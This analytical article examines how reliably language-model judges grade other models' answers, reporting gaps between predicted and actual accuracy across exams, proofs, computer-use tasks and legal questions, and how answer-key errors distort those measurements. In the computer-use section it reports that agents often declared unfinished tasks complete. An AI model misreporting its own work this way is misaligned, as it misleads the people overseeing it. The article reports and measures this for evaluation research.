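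Because of this instability, the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page ranks models by the answers that people have verified, not by the judges' verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the automatic judge on the most questions, 88 of 500, but ranks sixth because nobody has confirmed any of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on only 25 questions but ranks second, with three confirmed answers. The order is provisional because experts have checked only some of the answers that passed.

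### Answering skill and judging skill

Nie and colleagues built the UQ judges on the hypothesis that checking an answer to a hard question is easier than producing one. As evidence, they report that o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly about 65% of the time. They also found that accuracy rose faster for verdicts than for answers from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3.

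These two percentages are hard to compare because guessing rarely produces a correct answer on an exam without multiple choice, while a coin toss gives the right verdict half the time. Always saying "wrong" does even better, since most of the answers are wrong. The rise in the accuracy of verdicts could therefore come from greater strictness as well as greater skill.

Models that answered more questions correctly were usually better judges too, but there were exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3's verdicts were right more often. The paper also reports that when both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini used a multi-step procedure, Claude answered fewer questions correctly, but 73% of its verdicts were right, compared with 34% of o3-mini's.

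The second reversal disappears if judging skill means the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. In that procedure, o3-mini accepted 94% of correct answers and about 74% of wrong ones, a difference of 19 points. Claude accepted only 16% of correct answers, and its published rates imply that it accepted between 10% and 14% of wrong ones, a difference of six points at most. Claude got more verdicts right because it rejected nearly every answer, and most answers on the exam were wrong.

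The same could be true of o3 and Gemini, but the paper's table has no separate row for Gemini to check this against. The finding is still a practical reason not to choose a judge by its exam score, but it is weaker evidence that answering and judging are separate skills.

### Newer models on the same exam

All five models are now about a year and a half old, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. No one appears to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 models. The UQ site lists nine answer models but no new test of judges, and its only news item is the paper's release in August 2025. But other researchers have used the same exam for related experiments.

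*Trust but Verify* (2026) comes closest to measuring the gap. In it, GPT-5.5 answered 513 exam questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenged its answers in a dialogue. Gemini accepted 52% of the answers without revision, and 59% of those were correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report that 73.5% of GPT-5.5's correct first answers were accepted, as were 36.9% of its wrong ones.

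These figures imply that 215 of the 513 first answers were correct and that Gemini accepted 268. The predicted accuracy was therefore 52% and the actual accuracy 42%, a gap of about 10 points. Unlike in the UQ experiment, where the team had removed multiple-choice questions, these questions were all multiple-choice, and the judge could question the answer model before deciding.

The gap is much smaller than o3's 36 points with the plain prompt, but much of the improvement comes from GPT-5.5's answers being correct more often than the answers o3 judged. If GPT-5.5 had been right only 13% of the time and Gemini had kept the same acceptance rates, the predicted accuracy would have been about 42% and the gap about 29 points. Gemini accepted 37% of wrong answers, which is not far below o3's 45%.

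Results also varied by subject. In mathematics, Gemini accepted 67% of the answers, and 77% of those were correct. In physics, it accepted 21 of 37, but only seven of those were correct. In engineering, five of the 16 answers it accepted were correct, whereas 56% of the answers it did not accept unchanged ended up correct. The samples for individual subjects are small, so the engineering result may be a fluke.

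A pair of Anthropic models did worse on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues report that when one of the company's Sonnet models was paired with a smaller Haiku model, the judge accepted 25.0% of correct first answers and 32.1% of wrong ones, so acceptance was slight evidence that an answer was wrong. The predicted accuracy would still have looked modest, between those two rates, and readers could not have told from the score alone how poor the judging was.

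Recent judges also struggled to pick a correct answer from several answers to the same question. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 answers from Gemini 3 Pro to each of 649 exam questions and had seven models score them. The team left out questions for which none of the 50 answers was correct, so a perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer 100% of the time. Choosing at random was correct 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the best single judge, GPT-5.2, and 51.4% for choosing the answer with the highest average score from all seven. This suggests that newer judges still had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones on this exam, though the experiment does not measure over-optimism.

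The gap can be small even when actual accuracy is low. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges on 4,530 answers about solar-cell research, of which 20.4% were correct. Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the accuracy at 23.0%, which was 2.6 points too high. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, estimated it at 62.1%.

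## How large is the gap on other tasks, and when are judges too strict?

On other tasks, the gap between predicted and actual accuracy ranges from about +68 points to about −18. The highest figure comes from a judge that accepted nearly every failed attempt at a set of difficult computer tasks, and the lowest from one that rejected a lot of good programming feedback. Most of the studies report acceptance rates instead of gaps, but the formula given earlier converts these rates to gaps.

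### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all of the feedback. A comment was invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that the student hadn't written. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's comments valid.

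Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, a false acceptance rate above 75%. That is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 79% on the very hard exam questions with the detailed prompt. The gap was much smaller here because few of the comments were invalid. The experts' counts add up to 5,520 valid comments and 453 invalid ones, so even a judge that accepted everything would have overestimated the share of valid comments by only 7.6 points. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones would have overestimated it by about two points, or by about 36 points if half of the comments had been invalid.

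Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It rejected 53.5% of invalid comments, the most of any model, but accepted only 83.8% of valid ones, the fewest of any model. On the labelled comments, these rates imply about 890 wrong rejections and 210 wrong acceptances, so its predicted accuracy was about 11 points too low. It still distinguished valid from invalid comments better than most of the other models. Its acceptance rate was 37 points higher for valid comments than for invalid ones, compared with about 21 points for a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones.

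Most of the judges overestimated accuracy, which Jain and colleagues describe as a consistent pattern, but the largest single error was an underestimate. The model Qwen Coder Plus had an actual accuracy of 92.8%, and the judges' predictions ranged from 75.2% (17.6 points too low) to 97.6% (4.8 points too high). Formatting problems may explain some of the spread, since about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable.

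### Computer-use agents

Failures are much more common when AI agents operate a computer. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts to carry out instructions on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu desktops. Three people independently labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents succeeded in 43% of attempts. The judges saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions, but had no tools to check the result.

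Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of unfinished tasks. Many of these attempts ended with the agent declaring the task complete, and the judges relied heavily on what the agent wrote. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw affected only 5% to 7%.

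The study also has a harder subset of 284 attempts, of which 30% succeeded. The human annotators had disagreed on most attempts in this subset. The table shows the gaps that follow from the published acceptance rates for seven of the judges. The two acceptance rates are for the full set.

| Judge | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Gap, full set (points) | Gap, hard subset (points) |
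|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | +2 | +12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 12% | +3 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | +10 | +35 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | +16 | +55 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | +30 | +68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 13% | −1 | +9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 8% | −7 | −5 |

On the full set, 24 of the 27 judges were over-optimistic, though the gap was only a few points for the best of them. On the hard subset, 26 of the 27 were. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 280 of the 284 hard attempts, including 195 of the 198 failures.

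The hard subset has a higher share of failures, and those failures are harder to recognize. The second change matters more for Claude Opus 4.8. If it had kept its acceptance rates from the full set, the extra failures alone would have raised its gap from about two points to five. But it also made more mistakes on these attempts, which added another seven points. In particular, its false acceptance rate rose from 11% to 30%.

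Some judges don't fit the general pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly too strict on the full set but too lenient on the hard subset. GPT-5.2 was too strict on both. Its acceptance rates on the full set imply about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections, so Sun and colleagues can't be right that accepting unfinished tasks was the leading error of every judge.

### Mathematical answers

Automatic checkers also supply the rewards in a common training method, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors these checkers make.

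Programs that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with the answer key are usually too strict. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Many of the rejected answers are right but use different notation or formatting.

AI verifiers more often accept too much. On the competition problems of MATH-500, one AI verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. For answer models of different strength, these rates give the following gaps:

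| Actual accuracy of the answer model | Gap with the AI verifier | Gap with the rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +19 | −3 |
| 50% | +9 | −5 |
| 90% | −11 | −9 |

The AI verifier accepts wrong answers about twice as often as it rejects correct ones, yet it would underrate any model that solves more than about 67% of the problems. This matters because strong models now solve most problems of this kind.

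A few AI verifiers are strict with nearly every model. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so a model that is right half the time would score 31%. However, researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting other answers, and these may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too lenient or too strict depends less on its type than on what it tests and who built it. Tests that run a program usually err by accepting wrong programs. But in one study, 61.9% of the extra tests that an AI wrote to catch such programs were faulty and rejected a program known to be correct.

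A checker's error rates can also depend on the answers it receives. One AI verifier that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. So a better answer model doesn't always make the gap smaller. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 80% correct while the verifier's false acceptance rate rises from 32% to 83%. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts would make up 16% of all answers before the improvement and about 17% after it. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A verifier that misses many wrong answers may therefore also reject many correct ones on hard problems.

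### Mathematical proofs

Proofs are an exception to the rule that a reference answer makes judging easy. A judge can compare a number with the key, but a valid proof may take a completely different route from the reference, and a single false step can invalidate a proof that has followed the reference closely.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem was worth seven points. Experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs, with two graders for each one. Three AI judges then graded them too, using a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. Because graders gave partial credit, the counterpart of accuracy here is the share of the 42 available points. These are the averages over the 11 models:

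| Grader | Average points out of 42 | Share of points | Gap (points of percentage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.6 | 11% | |
| o4-mini | 9.4 | 22% | +12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5 | 42% | +31 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 | 45% | +34 |

The judges often gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. The most extreme case was o3-mini, which gave its own proofs 19.5 points when the experts gave them 0.9. It also ranked the models badly. The experts gave their highest score, 12.6, to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, but o3-mini put that model ninth of 11. It put QwQ first with 23.8 points, while the experts gave QwQ only 1.2. The best judge, o4-mini, almost matched the experts on DeepSeek-R1, giving it 12.0 points, but overrated all the other models.

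These judges date from early 2025. Newer ones still tend to be generous, according to *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compared seven AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick scored 42.5% of the solutions higher than the expert did and 8.7% lower. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.6% higher and 11.4% lower. GPT-5.2 Pro was the least lenient, but it still scored 30.9% of the solutions too high. These figures show how often a judge was generous but not by how much, so they can't be converted into gaps.

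In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions and tested 20 models on them. No model agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

A judge that has a reference solution and only has to pass or fail a proof may not need to be a strong model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reaches this conclusion from 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had graded.

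Some benchmarks make the judge's task easier. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues chose problems that ask for a proof but also have a known final answer. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, first compares the final answer with the key and then checks that the argument is complete. It was right on 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions, so the gap on that sample can't have been more than 6.5 points. For open-ended questions from science olympiads, *ScienceArena* (2026) reports that the judge's total scores were close to those of human medallists, but only after the developers gave it the experts' reasoning and made it score each part separately.

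### A legal test where the judge was too strict

GPT-4o underrated its own answers in the legal test mentioned earlier, accepting 62.1% where humans accepted 72.0%. The test, from *Beyond Case Law*, used questions about fire-safety rules that members of the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. The agency's official replies served as reference answers.

The published figures imply that GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers and only 3% of the wrong ones. At these rates, it would underrate any model that answers correctly more than about 18% of the time. It separated correct answers from wrong ones far better than most of the over-optimistic judges did.

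The paper gives two explanations for the strictness. GPT-4o sometimes rejected an answer that was consistent with the facts but less specific than it could have been. More often, the official reply was short, and GPT-4o treated it as complete and marked extra details in the answer as errors. The prompt may have contributed, because it required answers to be correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". Two of the paper's authors, who were not legal specialists, made the human judgments, but they agreed closely with each other and had access to the official replies and relevant laws.

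Judges can also be lenient on legal questions. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 tended to give legal essays higher scores than human examiners did. An essay earns points for several parts of an argument, whereas the fire-safety judge had to accept or reject each answer as a whole.

### Sixty judge designs with the same answer key

Even judges that are almost always right can err in opposite directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compares 60 judge designs, which combine ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design graded the same 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with access to the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, ranging from 92.7% to 98.3% across designs.

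The paper describes the direction of the errors with a measure called leniency:

leniency = wrong acceptances / (wrong acceptances + wrong rejections)

A judge has a leniency of 100% if all its errors are wrong acceptances and 0% if all are wrong rejections. The measure ignores how many errors there are, so it differs from both the false acceptance rate and the gap. To get the gap, one also needs the share of verdicts that are wrong:

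gap = share of wrong verdicts × (2 × leniency − 1)

Leniency ranged from 0% to 100% on the 124 answers where at least 90% of the designs, but not all, agreed. On these answers, every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b was a wrong rejection, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. This contrast is based on few errors. GPT-5.5, for example, made only five in 744 verdicts.

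Across all 600 answers, leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Combined with their error rates, these figures give gaps of about −0.8 and +5.6 points, respectively. The average gap across all 60 designs was about +1.3 points.

The prompt had a clear effect on the direction of the errors. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task, the middle one added some instructions and four examples, and the longest added detailed rules and more examples. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts across the ten models:

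| Prompt | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Leniency | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | +2.1 |
| Medium | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | +1.5 |
| Long | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | +0.2 |

The longest prompt almost eliminated the average gap, but it also produced the most errors. Compared with the shortest prompt, it prevented 81 wrong acceptances but added 150 wrong rejections. One of its rules was that a single critical error makes the whole response wrong, even if the final answer looks plausible. A judge that follows this rule may reject a response whose final answer matches the key.

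Nine of the ten models became stricter with the longest prompt, and some became too strict. DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors rose from 23 to 76 in 1,200 verdicts, and its gap went from about +1 to −3 points. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy or leniency.

The true error rates may be somewhat higher than these figures. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers took the verdict of at least 90% of the designs as the correct label. If all 60 designs accepted a wrong answer, the researchers would have counted it as correct.

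Even so, these results differ greatly from those of the UQ experiment, where judges with a plain prompt and no answer key were 36 to 76 points too high on questions from the same exam. The key is probably a major reason for the difference, though the judges here were also newer and the answers came from a much stronger model.

### Which conditions go with large gaps

The table lists the main measurements. The cell for the answer model's actual accuracy on the 60 designs is empty because the error counts give only the gap.

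| Task | Reference | Judge | Actual accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, hard subset | None | Qwen3-VL-30B | 30% | +68 |
| Olympiad proofs | Solution and marking scheme | o3-mini | 11% of points | +34 |
| Computer use, full set | None | Qwen3-VL-30B | 43% | +30 |
| Computer use, hard subset | None | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | +12 |
| Olympiad proofs | Solution and marking scheme | o4-mini | 11% of points | +12 |
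| Exam questions, 60 designs | Correct answer | Gemini 3.7 Flash | | +6 |
| Computer use, full set | None | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | +2 |
| Exam questions, 60 designs | Correct answer | GPT-5.6 Terra | | −1 |
| Computer use, full set | None | GPT-5.2 | 43% | −7 |
| Legal questions | Official reply | GPT-4o | 72% | −10 |
| Student programs | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | −11 |

All the gaps of 30 points or more occur where less than half of the work was correct and the judge had to follow a long proof or series of actions. Low accuracy alone does not produce a large gap. On the same 1,019 computer-use attempts, the gap was 30 points for Qwen3-VL-30B and two points for Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the task. Gaps also grow when failed work looks like successful work, as it does in the hard subset.

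A reference answer keeps the gap small when the judge only has to compare two short answers. It helped much less with the olympiad proofs, where the judge still had to find the errors in the argument.

Judges are most likely to be too strict when most of the answers are correct. They are also stricter when they hold answers to a narrower standard than human graders use, such as the exact content of a short official reply.

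## How far can the "actual" accuracy be trusted?

Every gap so far is the difference between a judge's score and a score from an answer key or human graders, and those reference scores also contain mistakes. If a judge accepts a correct answer that the key wrongly counts as incorrect, the judge looks over-optimistic even though it graded that answer correctly.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks where the damage is in a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original answer key gave the reticular formation, but *HLE-Verified* corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve begins. Under the original key, a judge that accepted "midbrain" would count as wrong.

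### What a wrong key does to the gap

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and 30 of its answers are correct, but the answer key is wrong for 10 of those 30. The model then scores 20%. A perfect judge would accept exactly the 30 correct answers and appear to have a gap of +10 points.

A key can also err in the model's favour, by counting a wrong answer as correct. Let *u* be the share of all answers that are correct but count as wrong, and *v* the share that are wrong but count as correct. Then

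measured gap = true gap + u − v

On a hard exam, *u* is probably larger than *v*. A wrong answer adds to *v* only if it matches the mistake in the key, whereas any correct answer to the same question adds to *u*.

Neither *u* nor *v* depends on the judge. Errors in the key therefore shift the measured gap by the same amount for every judge that grades the same answers. With the plain prompt in the UQ experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap was 40 points larger than o3's, and a perfect key would leave that difference unchanged.

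### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

The way the exam was made let errors through. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The makers also kept only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter if the models answer it correctly, because their answers are marked wrong.

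In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its human reviewers, with help from AI tools, compared the answers with published research. They found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

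Phan and colleagues give lower figures, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The counting rule may explain part of the difference from FutureHouse's result, since the 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed. A disputed answer may also be correct, because the dissenting expert could be wrong. The exam's makers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep updating.

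For *HLE-Verified*, published in February 2026, researchers at Alibaba and outside experts went through all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some corrections changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. When the fault was in the final answer, the answer was usually wrong rather than vague or incomplete. This was true of 97% of such faults in biology and medicine.

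The researchers then tested recent models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on the changed questions. These figures imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score.

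The rise of 8 to 12 points is a useful estimate of *u* − *v*, but it may be too high. Part of the rise comes from questions whose wording was corrected. The models answered these again, so that part doesn't show that their original answers were right. The reviewers also used AI models to find suspicious entries and suggest repairs, and they could re-examine a question because several strong models had failed it. They were therefore more likely to find key errors that lowered the models' scores than ones that raised them. On the other hand, the 689 undecided questions may contain further errors.

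### How much of a gap these errors could explain

The table shows what would remain of an 80-point gap and a 5-point gap under four assumptions about the key. The first two rows use the smallest and largest rises from the corrected exam. The last two assume that the answer model was right on every question with a faulty key, so they overstate the effect.

| Assumption | Points added to actual accuracy | 80-point gap becomes | 5-point gap becomes |
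|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rise after correction | 8 | +72 | −3 |
| Largest rise after correction | 12 | +68 | −7 |
| All answers that experts dispute are wrong | 15 | +65 | −10 |
| FutureHouse's error rate holds in every subject | 29 | +51 | −24 |

Errors in the answer key of the size found by correcting the exam would explain 10% to 15% of an 80-point gap. Even under the absurd assumption that all 1,832 questions the reviewers did not confirm without changes had wrong keys, and that the model answered every one correctly, its actual accuracy would rise by 73 points, leaving a gap of 7 points.

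But the same errors could more than account for a 5-point gap, so a judge with a measured gap of +5 on this exam might actually be slightly too strict.

In the UQ experiment, a correction of 8 to 12 points would still leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predicted accuracy at least 64 points too high with the plain prompt, but it would reduce o3's gap with the detailed prompt from about 16 points to between 4 and 8. The ten-point gap in the study of dialogues between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could disappear if that study used the original answer key.

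Errors in the answer key can distort a judge's measured precision even when they leave most of a large gap between predicted and actual accuracy intact. With the plain prompt, o3 accepted 246 answers, of which 51 were correct by the key. If the key had wrongly marked another 50 of the 500 answers incorrect, and o3 had accepted 78% of them, the same share as for the other correct answers, then 90 of the accepted answers would be correct. o3's precision would then be 37% instead of 21%.

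These errors matter much less when the judge also has the key, as in the comparison of 60 judge designs. A judge that follows a wrong key rejects the same correct answers that the key marks as wrong, so predicted and actual accuracy are both too low.

Measuring a small gap therefore requires cleaner questions, though not necessarily more of them. The 668 confirmed questions would be enough for many purposes. If a judge were wrong about a fifth of the answers to them, the margin of error on its gap would be between three and four points, just small enough to tell a five-point gap from zero.

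### Expert checks of unsolved questions

For unsolved questions, the actual accuracy depends on what experts can establish. Nie and colleagues found experts or the original askers to check answers to 91 of the 144 UQ questions with an answer that passed the default validator. The reviewers accepted an answer as correct for 10 of the 91 questions (11%), six of them in mathematics.

The figures for each model are small. They add up to more than the totals above because several models could pass on the same question.

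| Answer model | Passed the validator | Checked by people | Found correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The collection includes 25 questions that had attracted especially strong interest on Stack Exchange. The validator passed four answers to these, and none of the three that experts checked was correct. Across the whole collection, a common fault in the answers was citing references that don't exist. The validator missed these, since its models judged by reasoning and were not specialized in searching the web.

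The true share of correct answers among those that passed is probably higher than 11%, because correct answers are more likely to remain unchecked. Nie and colleagues point out that it is easier to prove an answer wrong than to prove it right. An expert can reject a proof after finding one false step but has to follow every step to confirm it, and an unsolved question has no known solution to compare the answer with.

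If none of the 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer, the share for all 144 would be 7%, and if all of them did, it would be 44%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same validator had a precision of 31%. For the unsolved questions to match that, about two-thirds of the unchecked ones would need a correct answer, compared with one in nine of those that people checked. That difference seems too large to come from which questions people chose to check, but this is hard to rule out because proofs are difficult to confirm.

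The team also ran a smaller check that avoids this selection, because reviewers judged every answer, including those the validator rejected. Four models answered 25 of the unsolved questions, 20 of them in mathematics. The validator passed 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and the human reviewers passed 4%, a gap of +8 points. For o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, neither the validator nor the reviewers passed any answers.

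The validator passed three of Gemini's answers, and the reviewers passed one of those three. The gap comes from just two answers, so it is weak evidence about how lenient the validator is. The validator and reviewers agreed on 92% of Gemini's answers and 100% of the other three models' answers, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 96% of Gemini's answers. Cohen's kappa for Gemini was 0.47.

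Reviewers also rated the validator's reasoning and found it accurate for only 76% of Gemini's answers, compared with 96% to 100% of the other models' answers. Reading this reasoning may have influenced the reviewers' own verdicts, in which case the agreement figures are too high.

### Expert grading of solutions to open mathematical problems

A larger test left few accepted answers ungraded. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) applied Google DeepMind's Aletheia to 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia is an agent built on Gemini that writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them.

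Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers. Human experts could grade 200 of these, and the other 12 were ambiguous. The experts found 137 of the 200 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem. The other 50 technically correct answers were valid for a different reading of the problem, partly because the database contained faulty problem statements.

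The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as correct. The verifier passed answers to 212 of 700 problems, a predicted accuracy of 30%. If it was right about everything it rejected, and the 12 ambiguous answers count as wrong, the actual accuracy was 9% by the looser standard and just under 2% by the stricter one, a gap of about 21 or 28 percentage points. A judge that checks only whether a proof is valid could be right about the 50 answers that meet only the looser standard and still overstate how many of the intended problems the system had solved.

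The label "open" was also unreliable. Feng and colleagues found earlier solutions in the literature for eight of the 13 problems, leaving five that seemed new. A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), reports that Aletheia solved four open problems on its own in this study. The survey also describes Erdős problem 397, one of several for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs. The problem turned out to be from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

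Formal proofs remove most of the doubt about whether an argument is valid. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose 68 problems from the 652 still listed as open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). No AI judge grades the proofs, so leniency can't inflate the score. People still have to check that each formal statement matches what Erdős meant, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

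## Why do judges accept wrong answers?

Errors in answer keys explain only a small part of the largest gaps, so judges do accept many wrong answers. Research suggests three reasons. The judge may make the same mistake as the answer model. The answer may contain an error that is hard to notice because everything after it follows logically. Or a plausible explanation may make the judge less strict.

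Researchers have different kinds of evidence for these mechanisms. They have tested the effect of explanations in controlled experiments. For shared mistakes, they have mostly counted how often models give the same wrong answers. For hidden errors, they have compared strong and weak answer models, but the account of what goes wrong inside an answer relies on a correlation and a few worked examples.

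### Shared mistakes

A judge without an answer key can solve the question itself and compare its result with the answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy "solve-and-match" and reports that judges often use it even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A judge whose own solution is wrong will reject a correct answer and accept a wrong answer that contains the same mistake.

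One of their cases is a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks one of the two balls that share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, calculated 1/5 and therefore rejected the correct answer. If the answer model had also arrived at 1/5, the match would have counted in its favour.

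When two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred would have picked the same one a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. The study also covered 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where questions had up to ten options. There, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

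Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of these shared errors are probably mistakes in the answer key, where both models gave the right answer and were marked wrong.

### How shared mistakes inflate a score

The same paper used these answers to simulate judges. It took one model's own choices as the answer key and graded all the other models against them. The simulated judge therefore accepts an answer in two cases: when both models are right, and when both are wrong in the same way. The answer model's actual accuracy also has two parts, the questions that both models get right and those that only the answer model gets right. Subtracting one from the other removes the questions that both get right:

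gap = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(answer model right, judge wrong)

Suppose the judge would answer 80% of the questions correctly and the answer model 60%. In the table's first case, the models tend to fail on the same questions, and both are right on 55% of all questions. In the second, their failures are independent, so both are right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. In both cases, when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

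| Share of questions | Failures overlap | Failures independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 48% |
| Only the answer model right | 5% | 12% |
| Only the judge right | 25% | 32% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 8% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9% | 4.8% |
| Predicted accuracy | 64% | 52.8% |
| Gap (points) | +4 | −7.2 |

If the models failed independently, this judge would be too strict, because it would reject every correct answer to a question it got wrong itself. If the models also gave the same wrong answer only by chance, a third of the time when both were wrong, the gap would be about −9 points. Overlapping failures make the judge over-optimistic because it has more shared mistakes to accept and fewer correct answers to reject.

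The overlap raises the true acceptance rate from 80% to 92% and the false acceptance rate from 12% to 22.5%. The difference between the two rates, a simple measure of how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, rises only from 68 to 69.5 percentage points. Judging by these rates alone, the effect looks like a lower acceptance threshold.

The formula also explains why the simulated judges in the study inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves and deflated those of stronger ones. Two models agree equally often whichever of them is the judge. If the models in the example swapped roles, the 60% model would still accept 64% of the answers, but 80% of the answers would be right, so the gap would be −16 points instead of +4.

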